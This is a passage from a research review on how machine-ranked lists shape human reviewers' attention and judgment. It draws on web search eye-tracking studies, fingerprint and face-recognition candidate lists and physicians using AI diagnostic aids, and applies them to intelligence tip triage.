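An item's chance of being seen depends on how likely the items above it are to satisfy the reader and end the search. If each item has a 30% chance of doing so, 70% of readers reach rank 2 but only 0.7% reach rank 15. If the chance is 5%, 95% reach rank 2 and 49% reach rank 15.

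The cascade model fits an analyst who wants the answer to one question, such as who owns a phone number. It fits a tip examiner less well, because finding one threat doesn't finish the job. But an examiner who finds something serious at rank 3 may spend the rest of the shift on it, and the tips below would wait as they do in the model.

### Swapping and reversing Google's results

Eye tracking directly measures which results people look at. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions using Google, and got usable eye recordings from 29. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first much more. Attention fell sharply after about the sixth result, where the visible screen ended. Students who scrolled past that point looked at the remaining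 results fairly evenly, so part of the apparent effect of rank is due to screen size.

Students might have preferred the first result simply because it was better, so the researchers ran a second phase with 16 usable participants. Six saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page reversed. None suspected manipulation. Separate judges rated how relevant the results looked.

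Adding together the normal and swapped groups gives these counts for pages where a student clicked exactly one of the top two results:

| More relevant of the two | Clicked only the top result | Clicked only the second result |
|---|---|---|
| Top result | 34 | 2 |
| Second result | 15 | 9 |

The more relevant result received 34 of 36 clicks when it was on top and 9 of 24 when it was second. If position had no influence, the two shares would have been about the same. The difference is large, but it comes from eleven students, and the significance tests treat each page as independent even though each student contributed many pages.

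When the results were reversed, students only partly corrected for the bad ranking. The average rank of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. It would have stayed at 2.66 if students had clicked purely by position, and moved to about 8.3 (11 − 2.66, on a page of ten) if they had picked the same results wherever they appeared. By this rough measure, they went about a quarter of the way. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues) reported that students given degraded rankings examined the results more closely but were still less successful.

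### Failing to look, or trusting the ranking

In 2005, Joachims and colleagues concluded that students trusted Google's ability to judge relevance. Their longer account, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), concluded that position strongly influenced clicks but treated trust only as a conjecture.

The caution seems right. In the first phase, students who clicked the top result had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time. The eye tracker missed some glances, so the true figure may be higher, but many students probably clicked before they had seen the alternative. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes how people may click high results to save effort or because they take a high rank as a sign of expertise they can trust.

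Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, came closer to separating them. They placed the best result for each task at one of six ranks on a page of ten, and recorded whether people looked at it and whether they clicked it. Eighteen experienced searchers, aged 18 to 50, each did twelve tasks. Half the tasks were to find a particular website, which is usually easy to recognize from its title, and half were to find a piece of information, which could be on any of several pages.

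| Rank of the best result | Website tasks: looked | Website tasks: clicked | Information tasks: looked | Information tasks: clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | 89% | 83% | 94% | 33% |
| 4 | 72% | 39% | 89% | 17% |
| 5 | 56% | 33% | 44% | 17% |
| 7 | 56% | 33% | 39% | 6% |
| 8 | 56% | 22% | 22% | 0% |

Both steps got worse further down. In the information tasks, nearly everyone looked at the best result when it was at rank 2, but only a third clicked it. At rank 4, sixteen of the eighteen looked and three clicked. This contradicts the simplest version of the formula, in which rank affects only whether people look. A more accurate version would let the chance of choosing an item depend on rank too:

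P(opened at rank k) = P(examined at rank k) × P(chosen, given examined at rank k)

Guan and Cutrell suspected that people trusted the search engine over their own sense of relevance, and participants did strongly expect to find what they wanted in the top five results. But the data cover only people's first visit to the results page, and someone unsure which result was best might reasonably try the top one and plan to come back. Each cell also had eighteen people, so one person changes its percentage by more than five points.

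The tip summaries in a queue probably resemble the information tasks more than the website tasks, because few summaries make it obvious that the full text describes a real plot. The right remedy also depends on why analysts neglect items. A bigger screen may help an analyst who hasn't looked at an item, but not one who has looked at it and deferred to the ranking.

### Readers with more training or more at stake

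A decade later, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the swapping and reversal experiment with 25 students in Germany for *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. Most of the students studied library and information management or a related subject, so they were unusually well trained in searching.

These students corrected for the bad ranking much better. On normal pages, about 80% of first clicks went to the top result and none went to the last five. On reversed pages, about half of the students' first clicks went to that same result, now at the bottom. They also spent longer on reversed pages, averaging 37.6 seconds against 16.5 on normal ones. Position had more influence than relevance on what they looked at, but much less on what they clicked.

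The researchers thought that courses on web searching and a general improvement in people's search skills over ten years might explain the difference from the earlier study. Another possible reason is that the students couldn't type a new query when the results looked poor, so reading on was one of their few options. The students also rated relevance themselves after searching, and people may rate a result more highly once they have chosen it. Still, the experiment shows that people can find a good item at the bottom of a short list.

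E-mail search is closer to analysis in another way, because people often know what they are looking for and can recognize it. Position still mattered in the e-mail and file searches that Wang and colleagues studied. Shuffling the results lowered the mean reciprocal rank of the ones people clicked by about 14% for e-mail and 31% for files. Some of that drop is automatic, since shuffling pushes good results down and even people who found their items regardless of position would have had to look further for them.

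*Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (Färber, Coutinho and Yuan, 2023) describes position bias as widespread in academic search and cites a 2004 finding that 65% of people click the first result that seems relevant without thoroughly evaluating the full list. That finding concerns search lists in general, so it is weak evidence about how scholars behave when a review or a grant depends on being thorough and missing a relevant paper could embarrass them.

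Attention can also fall faster than relevance. Schultheiß and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis in which the first result received 31% of all clicks and the first five received more than two-thirds. They also cite work by Schaer and colleagues, who found that judges rated top results only slightly more relevant than results much further down. Where that is true, people skip items that are nearly as relevant as the ones they read.

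Recruiters are the closest of these groups to triage staff, because they review files about people and must justify their choices. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, worked with the human resources department of a large European company. Some searches there covered the whole pool of applicants, so professionals do sometimes read to the end, but others stopped partway. The staff aimed to spend about one minute on each applicant. At that pace, 4,300 tips a day would take almost 72 hours to read, so how far people get depends on staffing as much as on motivation.

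### Moving a tip from rank 2 to rank 15

Suppose an analyst browses a list of 20 tips the way Guan and Cutrell's participants browsed search results. If the software lowers a relevant tip's score and the tip drops from rank 2 to rank 15, how much less likely is the analyst to open it?

The measurements stop at rank 8, so any figure for rank 15 needs an assumption. Attention might level off after rank 8, once someone has started scrolling, or it might keep falling at the average rate between ranks 2 and 8. For information tasks, looking fell from 94% at rank 2 to 22% at rank 8, or by about 21.5% per rank. Seven more ranks at that rate would bring it to 22% × 0.785⁷, or about 4%.

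Few people looked at the lowest ranks, so it is safer to combine ranks 4, 5, 7 and 8 when estimating the chance that someone opens an item after looking at it. At those ranks, people looked at the best result 35 times in the information tasks and clicked it 7 times, or 20%. In the website tasks, they looked at it 43 times and clicked it 23 times, or 53%.

| Kind of tip | Opened at rank 2 (measured) | Opened at rank 15 if attention levels off | Opened at rank 15 if attention keeps falling |
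|---|---|---|---|
| Summary makes its importance obvious | 83% | 30% | 17% |
| Summary is ambiguous | 33% | 4% | 0.8% |

People become about seven times less likely to open the ambiguous tip in the better case and about 40 times less likely in the worse one. In the better case, most of the drop, a factor of 4.3, comes from people not looking at the tip. The rest comes from people who look at it and choose something else.

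These estimates are probably too pessimistic for an analyst whose job is to clear the list. One who reads all 20 tips will open the relevant one wherever it is. If the analyst reads everything on half the days and browses like a web user on the other half, the ambiguous tip has about a 67% chance of being opened at rank 2 and a 50 to 52% chance at rank 15. Reading thoroughly greatly reduces the penalty for a low rank, but analysts are likely to be least thorough on the busiest days.

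### When someone has to score every item

Order can affect judgment even when people read every item. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, review many examples of this. In figure skating, performing one place later raises a skater's percentile by 2% on average. Court and loan decisions tend to be the opposite of the previous one, possibly because people expect a run of similar cases to end.

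Their explanation is that people score each item by comparing it with those they have seen so far. In their model, the score given to the item at position t is:

score = x(t, r) + noise

Here r is the item's rank among the first t items, where a higher number means a better item, and x is the average score an evaluator gives for that combination of r and t. For a given position, x always rises with r. The researchers found evidence for this relative scoring, and for order effects, in experiments where online workers did a simple rating task.

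They didn't study machine-sorted queues, but the model suggests a problem with them. In a perfectly sorted queue, every new item is the weakest so far, so r is always 1. An analyst who scores by comparison might mark down a serious tip at rank 15 only because the fourteen before it were more alarming. The figure-skating result was the opposite, with later skaters getting higher marks, but skaters don't perform in descending order of quality. Alvarez and colleagues cite a closer comparison, a study of college admissions officers by Echterhoff and colleagues, in which the same applicant did better after weak applicants than after strong ones.

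Experience should help. Wang and Pananjady point out that full-time essay graders see so many essays that they develop a stable sense of the standard. A tip examiner may have a similar sense for bomb threats, but probably not for a new kind of threat.

Order also matters when people stop after finding enough candidates. Alvarez and colleagues distinguish two goals for a screener who has to choose k candidates. A "best-k" screener evaluates everyone and takes the k with the highest scores. A "good-k" screener takes the first k who meet a minimum standard and ignores the rest.

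Suppose an analyst has to refer two of five tips, and would rate them, in queue order, at 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. With a minimum standard of 0.55, a good-k analyst refers the first and third tips and never opens the fifth, which is the best. A best-k analyst refers the third and fifth, and would choose the same two tips however the queue was ordered.

Fatigue can make order matter even for the best-k analyst. Suppose that tiredness lowers each rating by 0.08 for every tip already read. The five ratings become 0.60, 0.32, 0.54, 0.26 and 0.58, so the analyst now refers the first and fifth tips, although the third is better than the first. Alvarez and colleagues found in simulations that a screener who tires treats similar candidates differently depending on their position. They assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so an agency can't use the simulations to estimate how quickly its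 own analysts' judgment drifts during a shift.

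## How rank affects fingerprint and face examiners

Fingerprint examiners took part in the closest controlled test of whether a machine's ranking changes how experts judge an item once they open it. Police laboratories search for the source of a crime-scene mark with an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), which returns a ranked queue of possible matches.

*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes the usual steps in a fingerprint search. An examiner first decides whether the mark is clear enough to search. The examiner, the software or both then record its features, such as the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. These points form a map, which the system compares with the maps of the prints in its database. The system scores the prints for similarity and lists the best candidates. An examiner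 then typically compares the top 10 to 20 with the mark by eye.

Examiners see only the candidates on the list, so if the list holds 20, they won't see a true match ranked 21st. Gibb and Riemen also warn that if 95% of matches turn up at rank 1, examiners may pay less attention to lower-ranked candidates or skip them.

### Moving the true match

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested 23 working examiners, who used their routine work software and believed the test marks were real cases. This is a major strength of the design because people who know they are in a study of bias may be more careful than usual.

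The researchers used 160 marks of medium or low quality and had the true match for each one. They took the other candidates from an AFIS search of just over 3,000 sets of fingerprints. Half the marks came with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20. Some lists had no true match. In the others, the researchers put it in one of four positions:

- top (rank 1)
- high (rank 2 of 10, or 3 of 20)
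- low (rank 8 of 10, or 15 of 20)
- bottom (rank 10 of 10, or 20 of 20)

Different examiners got different versions of the list for the same mark. They had to compare every candidate, even after finding a match, and record each as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200 across all examiners.

The true match was on about half of the lists. Examiners missed it 502 times out of 1,832 (27.4%), either by excluding it or by calling it inconclusive. Dror and Wertheim give the miss rates by position, and the counts below are the ones that reproduce those rates and the total:

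| Position of the true match | Lists | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 920 | 241 | 26.2% |
| High | 304 | 86 | 28.3% |
| Low | 304 | 95 | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 304 | 80 | 26.3% |

Examiners did almost exactly as well with a match at the bottom as with one at the top. Position had no statistically significant main effect (p = .336). If position made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about a third of the time.

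Examiners missed 28.6% of the matches in the three lower positions combined, 2.4 percentage points more than in the top position. A simple 95% confidence interval for that difference, treating every comparison as independent, runs from about 2 points fewer misses in the lower positions to about 6 points more. A very large effect of rank on misses is therefore unlikely, but the experiment doesn't rule out a modest one.

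### Less time on lower candidates

Examiners spent longer on the true match when it was at rank 1 than when the same print appeared lower down (p < .001 for position overall). This was true even compared with the bottom position, where the recorded time also included pressing buttons to submit the whole batch.

Examiners may have looked longer because they expected the top candidate to match. But they may also have needed extra time at the start of each list to become familiar with the mark, which would happen even if the list were in random order.

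Quick comparisons were more likely to be wrong, and the link between speed and error was stronger for matches below the top (p = .007 for the interaction). Dror and Wertheim's fitted model can be written as two equations:

log-odds of a miss, match at the top = 0.62 − 0.31 × ln(time)

log-odds of a miss, match lower down = 1.97 − 0.59 × ln(time)

If the times are in seconds, as seems likely, the model predicts that an examiner who spends 30 seconds on the true match will miss it 39% of the time when it is at the top of the list and 49% of the time when it is lower down. The predicted miss rates are equal at about 130 seconds. At five minutes, they are 24% at the top and 20% lower down, so a low rank becomes a slight advantage.

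Dror and Wertheim concluded that ranking increased misses by reducing the time some examiners spent on lower candidates. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they randomized position but examiners chose how long to spend on each print. A short comparison could reflect carelessness or a mark with little detail. The researchers caution that the link between time and error is only a correlation. If a low rank made examiners hurry, and hurrying caused many misses, the miss rates in the table should differ more than they do.

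### False matches near the top

Examiners wrongly declared a match 49 times in more than 53,000 comparisons with non-matching prints. Most of these errors occurred at ranks 1 and 2. Some clustering there is expected, because the software ranks the prints most similar to the mark highest, and those are the easiest to mistake for a match.

Dror and Wertheim argued that similarity alone couldn't explain the false identifications, because examiners also made them when the true match was further down the same list. On the 20-candidate lists, examiners made four such errors, all at rank 1 or 2. But a similar-looking print can fool an examiner whether or not the true match comes later. The researchers moved only the true match, so the wrong prints near the top were probably still the most similar ones.

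Many of the 49 errors may also have been slips. In 37 cases the examiner had marked more than one print on the same list as a match, which examiners knew couldn't be right. Examiners told the researchers the likely cause was clicking a button two or three times or getting into the habit of clicking the wrong one. Dror and Wertheim were reasonably hesitant to discard these cases, because rank might affect how carefully people click.

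Excluding the possible slips leaves twelve false identifications. These still tend to fall toward the top of the list, but the tendency is significant only for the 10-candidate lists (p = .007), not the 20-candidate lists (p = .090). The exclusion removes all four errors on 20-candidate lists that contained the true match.

### Two more experiments

For the second experiment, Dror and Wertheim used new prints and exaggerated the differences between scores on some lists but not others. They also shuffled the prints on some lists, so that neither rank nor score reflected how closely a candidate resembled the mark.

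Examiners missed 304 of 1,224 true matches, and they missed significantly more on the shuffled lists (p = .004). If about half the lists were shuffled, examiners missed roughly 21% of matches in the original order and 28% after shuffling. This is the best evidence in the three experiments that AFIS output can change whether experts recognize a match.

The experiment doesn't show whether examiners were responding to the true match's rank, its score or both, because shuffling also cut its average score from 2,936 to 1,539. Exaggerating the score differences alone had no clear effect on misses (p = .186). An agency that shows analysts both the rank and the score would have reason to worry whichever one influenced the examiners.

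Examiners also made 31 false identifications, again concentrated near the top. If this pattern held on the shuffled lists alone, similarity couldn't explain it, but the researchers analyzed shuffled and unshuffled lists together.

The third experiment combined all the changes, and the earlier effects on misses mostly disappeared. Examiners missed 285 of 1,832 true matches, or 15.6%. Neither the position of the match (p = .884) nor shuffling (p = .568) had a significant main effect on misses. Position no longer had a significant effect on viewing time (p = .299), which is further evidence against the idea that examiners always need longer for the first candidate.

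Dror and Wertheim then used a stepwise procedure, which starts with many possible factors and keeps those that improve the fit. The resulting model included an interaction between position and time, but in the opposite direction from the first experiment. Longer comparisons went with relatively more misses when the match was below the top position. Stepwise selection can easily pick up chance patterns, so this is weak evidence of a reversal, and it doesn't replicate the original finding.

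### A stronger claim in the 2012 abstract

Dror, Wertheim and colleagues published the first experiment in a journal in 2012 as *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*. In the abstract of the 2011 report, they had written that position affected examiners "especially for lower comparison time". The 2012 abstract omits that qualification when it reports the effect of position on false exclusions and false inconclusives, and it doesn't mention the two later experiments.

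In the first fingerprint experiment, the researchers moved only the true match, and examiners recognized it about as often at the bottom of the list as at the top. Later writers have sometimes claimed a broader effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) write that the researchers randomized the order of the search results and found that examiners more often matched whichever print landed on top.

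Examiners in the first experiment looked longer at the top candidate. False identifications also tended to be near the top, but they were rare, and similarity may explain many of them. It is still uncertain whether a low rank makes an expert miss a true match, since the clearest sign of this came from the shuffled lists in the second experiment and didn't recur in the third.

### Lists of similar faces

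Face-recognition systems also return candidate lists, which passport offices use to check whether an applicant already holds a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people use such lists. They put the candidates in random order, so the experiment didn't test the effect of rank, but it does show how often people make mistakes when the list is unranked.

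The software searched more than a million Australian passport photos for the eight faces most similar to each applicant. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the weakest candidate with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had up to 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that none of the faces matched.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
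| Passport officers who review lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers did no better than untrained people, although they checked an average of 60 candidate lists a day. Those who had worked there longer weren't more accurate. White and colleagues suggest that the software makes the task harder, because a search of a million faces turns up strangers who look remarkably like the applicant. The NSA's search of 55 million phones had a similar problem when it turned up a journalist whose travel resembled a courier's.

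When the applicant was on the list, the specialists were much less likely than the other groups to pick the wrong face, but about equally likely to decide that the applicant wasn't there. Their expertise seems to have protected them from something like the commission errors people make with automation, but not from missing the target. With only seven specialists, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest difference in misses. It also can't separate the effects of training from those of natural ability.

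Many people who use these systems have less training than the specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report finding that only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it.

### What a displayed answer changes

If the software shows a verdict beside each face, the verdict could distract people and make them worse at telling faces apart, or it could change how much resemblance they require before declaring a match. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) found that labels such as "same" and "different" affected people's accuracy, and thought the labels might be drawing attention away from the faces.

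Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how labels affect face matching with 343 volunteers, after excluding 33 who misjudged photos of celebrities. The volunteers rated twelve pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw no labels. The others saw a label on every pair, supposedly from a computer or from another person. For each pair, half of the volunteers who saw labels saw "same" and the other half saw "different", so the labels carried no information overall.

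| Label shown | Called a true match "the same" | Called a non-match "the same" |
|---|---|---|
| "Same" | 72% | 25% |
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% |

A "different" label made people less likely to say that two faces matched, whether or not the faces did match. The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two categories apart from their threshold for choosing one of them. The labels had no clear effect on ability, but a "different" label raised the threshold for calling two faces a match. The average rating shifted by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, and labels from a computer and from a person had almost the same effect.

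This experiment meets the strict test of anchoring because only the label varied. If scores on tips work the same way, an analyst who sees a low score could read the tip as carefully as one who sees a high score and still demand more evidence before escalating it. Telling analysts to read more closely might not correct that difference. But Howard and colleagues tested members of the public on pairs of photos, with no ranked list and no consequences for mistakes.

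Reviewers can also rely more on the algorithm when the evidence is worse. A follow-up, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that reviewers were less accurate and relied more on the algorithm's answer when faces were masked. They remained just as confident, apparently because they didn't notice how much they were relying on the algorithm.

Stewart and Kukucka tested something closer to a ranked list. They asked 149 people recruited online to compare a suspect's face with three candidates, none of whom was the suspect. Each candidate had a randomly assigned "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. The candidate with the highest score always came first, so the effect of rank can't be separated from the effect of score.

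| Score | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

People thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the suspect, but they were no more likely to identify him. In a second task, the researchers assigned fictional background details instead of scores. The candidate with a record of similar crimes received 51.2% of the identifications, compared with 26.2% for the one who had been in prison at the time and 22.6% for the one who had served in the military.

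The contrast suggests that a story about someone may be more persuasive than a number. That would matter for triage software that shows a summary or an explanation along with the score. But the first task used White faces and the second Black faces, so the tasks differed in more than the kind of information. Participants also did each task only once, and most did badly on a check of whether they remembered what they had seen.

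### From candidate lists to tips

The examiners in Dror and Wertheim's study had to compare every candidate, so skipped candidates can't explain the effect of rank on their judgments. Analysts facing thousands of tips can leave the lower-ranked ones unread, and some fingerprint offices let examiners stop once they find a match.

A rough calculation suggests that neglect is the bigger danger. In the first fingerprint experiment, examiners recognized 74% of the true matches at the top and 69% of those in the low position, a difference that could be due to chance. The more optimistic estimate from web searchers put the chance of opening an ambiguous item at 33% at rank 2 and 4% at rank 15. Applying both sets of figures to one tip gives:

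- near the top: 0.33 × 0.74 = 0.24
- low down: 0.04 × 0.69 = 0.03

Even if the low rank had no effect on judgment, the second figure would still round to 0.03. Analysts may behave differently from web searchers, but rank's effect on their judgment would be the larger problem only if rank affected which tips they open far less than it affected which results the searchers clicked.

Still, rank could affect analysts' judgment more than it affected the fingerprint examiners'. A fingerprint examiner can compare each candidate with the mark on the screen, while a tip examiner often has only a caller's account and no reference for what a real plot looks like. The mask experiment suggests that people rely more on the machine when they have less information. Analysts also have less reason to discount other items because of a high-ranked one. A fingerprint list can contain at most one true match, so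 a convincing candidate at rank 1 is good evidence against the others, but a real threat at rank 1 doesn't make the tip at rank 15 any less likely to be real.

Real threats are also much rarer than the targets in these experiments. True matches appeared on about half of the lists in both the first fingerprint experiment and the passport experiment, but White and colleagues cite one estimate that about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. They expect reviewers to miss a larger share of fraud when it is this rare, because people in laboratory studies of photo-ID checks were worse at detecting mismatches when mismatches were rare.

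## How physicians respond to ranked lists of diagnoses

A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first. For sudden, severe chest pain, a physician might list a heart attack, a tear in the aorta and a blood clot in the lung, then order tests to tell them apart. When a physician enters findings into diagnostic decision-support software, it returns a similar list, ranked by how well each disease fits the findings. Physicians can add diagnoses that the software left out, which the fingerprint examiners couldn't do with their candidate lists.

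A ranked list of diagnoses can lead a physician to a wrong answer in three ways. The physician may adopt a wrong suggestion (especially one at the top), drop a correct diagnosis they had already considered, or never consider a correct diagnosis that is missing from the list. The first two resemble what aviation psychologists described as commission errors, and the third resembles what they described as omission errors. A trial that records only final answers does not distinguish among the three.

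### Diagnoses gained and lost

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested the diagnostic programs ILIAD and QMR at three US academic medical centers. The 216 participants were faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students in equal numbers. Each listed possible diagnoses for nine difficult cases based on real patients, then consulted one of the programs and wrote a new list.

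The correct diagnosis appeared on 39.5% of lists before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards, and students benefited the most. Participants added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases but dropped it in 117.

No comparison group reconsidered the cases without software, so some participants may have changed their answers simply because they thought about the case again. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, included such a comparison. They tested AMIE, a Google language model designed for diagnosis, with 20 clinicians and 302 difficult cases from a medical journal. Two clinicians read each case and wrote their own lists of diagnoses. One then revised the list using search engines and standard references, while the other could also use AMIE.

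The table shows how often people in both studies lost or gained the correct diagnosis. The denominators for AMIE and search are worked out from the published percentages.

| Aid | Had the correct diagnosis, then dropped it | Lacked the correct diagnosis, then added it |
|---|---|---|
| ILIAD or QMR | 117 of 764 (15%) | 232 of 1,171 (20%) |
| Search and references | 12 of 109 (11%) | 37 of 193 (19%) |
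| AMIE | 11 of 94 (12%) | 73 of 208 (35%) |

Clinicians dropped correct diagnoses about as often with AMIE as with search, so AMIE probably didn't cause most of those errors. The same may be true of many of the correct diagnoses dropped in the 1999 study, although its cases and participants were different.

Clinicians listed a median of eight diagnoses with AMIE, compared with seven with search and six without help. But they ranked the correct diagnosis first about as often with AMIE (25.2% of lists) as with search (24.3%). AMIE helped them include the correct diagnosis much more than it helped them rank it first. That would be of limited benefit to an agency that had time to follow up only the first explanation. Google's researchers were also testing their own company's model, on cases that the journal had published because they were puzzling.

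### Adopting a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan in which researchers planted errors in a language model's advice to study automation bias. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

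Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group with flawed recommendations. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, first-choice accuracy in those cases was about 29 points lower.

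This is good evidence that wrong advice harms physicians' judgment even when they have had training and don't have to look at the advice. But the trial compared final answers, so it doesn't distinguish physicians who dropped a correct diagnosis from those who never had one. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

The suggestions in these experiments are wrong unusually often. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. People might check less carefully if the software were wrong only once in a few hundred cases.

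A physician who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) could check this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, because the AI produced suggestions in every consultation but physicians saw them only in some. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, and a computer randomly chose which consultations would show the suggestions live.

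When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. Most of the agreement would therefore probably have happened anyway. The 17-point difference is consistent with automation bias but isn't statistically significant (p = .09). Across all consultations, the AI raised how often the physician's top three diagnoses included a correct one from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the system.

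### Dropping a correct answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how often physicians give up a correct answer. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

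Those 23 were only 4% of the 521 answers that physicians initially got right, but that figure greatly understates how susceptible they were to bad advice, because the assistant was also right in most of the 521 cases. In the 48 cases where the physician was right and the assistant was wrong, physicians gave up the correct answer 17 times, or 35%.

The sources seem to have influenced the physicians' decisions. Physicians abandoned the correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. However, the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the answer, and someone already persuaded by an answer may be more inclined to see support for it.

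Some evidence suggests that physicians copy AI less in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but such a comparison could easily miss a physician who occasionally adopts a wrong diagnosis.

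### When the correct diagnosis isn't on the list

Older programs could suggest only the diseases in their databases, which covered 920 diseases in the version of ILIAD used in the 1999 study and 623 in QMR. If a patient had any other disease, the list could not include the correct diagnosis. Language models don't have a fixed catalog, but AMIE's lists still lacked the correct diagnosis in 41% of its difficult cases.

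In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) asked 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital to read 16 case histories from real patients and write up to three diagnoses for each within two minutes. Half of the physicians also saw an AI system's list of ten candidate diagnoses for each case. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's list included the correct diagnosis in eight of the 16.

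| Cases | Correct with the list | Correct without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the AI's list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Correct diagnosis missing from the AI's list | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| All cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |

The list appears to have helped when it included the correct diagnosis and hurt when it didn't, but neither difference is statistically significant. When the correct diagnosis was missing, a simple 95% confidence interval for the list's effect runs from about 22 points worse to 6 points better.

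Harada and colleagues use "omission error" differently from the aviation researchers, to mean a physician's failure to write down a correct diagnosis that was on the list. Physicians who saw the list made 14 such errors in 88 answers. Those without it missed the same diagnoses in 24 of 88 answers, so the 14 errors can't all be attributed to the list.

In a second analysis of the same trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) counted how often physicians wrote down a diagnosis that was on the AI's list. Among physicians who saw the list, 70.2% of diagnoses were on it, compared with 55.1% among those who didn't see it. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, 56% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw it still matched one of its wrong candidates, about 15 points more than in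 the other group. The list affected physicians' second and third choices more than their first. Because physicians had room for only three diagnoses, a wrong candidate from the list could displace one they would otherwise have written down.

This is the closest any of these trials comes to measuring whether physicians fail to consider a diagnosis because the software left it out. If the estimates in the table are right, a list improves accuracy on average only when it contains the correct answer in more than about 41% of cases. Suppose an intelligence agency's software lists the correct explanation for 80% of familiar threats and 20% of novel ones. By Harada's estimates, accuracy would rise by about 7.5 points for familiar threats and fall by about 4 points for novel ones. The data are too noisy for an agency to rely on these numbers, but an aid could plausibly improve overall accuracy while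 making analysts worse at recognizing novel threats.

Lists without the correct diagnosis are common outside experiments too. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* found the correct diagnosis on only half of the top-ten lists from an AI system in clinical use. Diagnostic errors were about twice as common when the list included the correct diagnosis as when it didn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that physicians simply follow the list.

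### Suggestions before or after the physician's own search

Physicians usually think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient, and these guide what they ask next. Seeing a ranked list early can therefore affect what they look for, whereas physicians who see it late may have already settled on a diagnosis.

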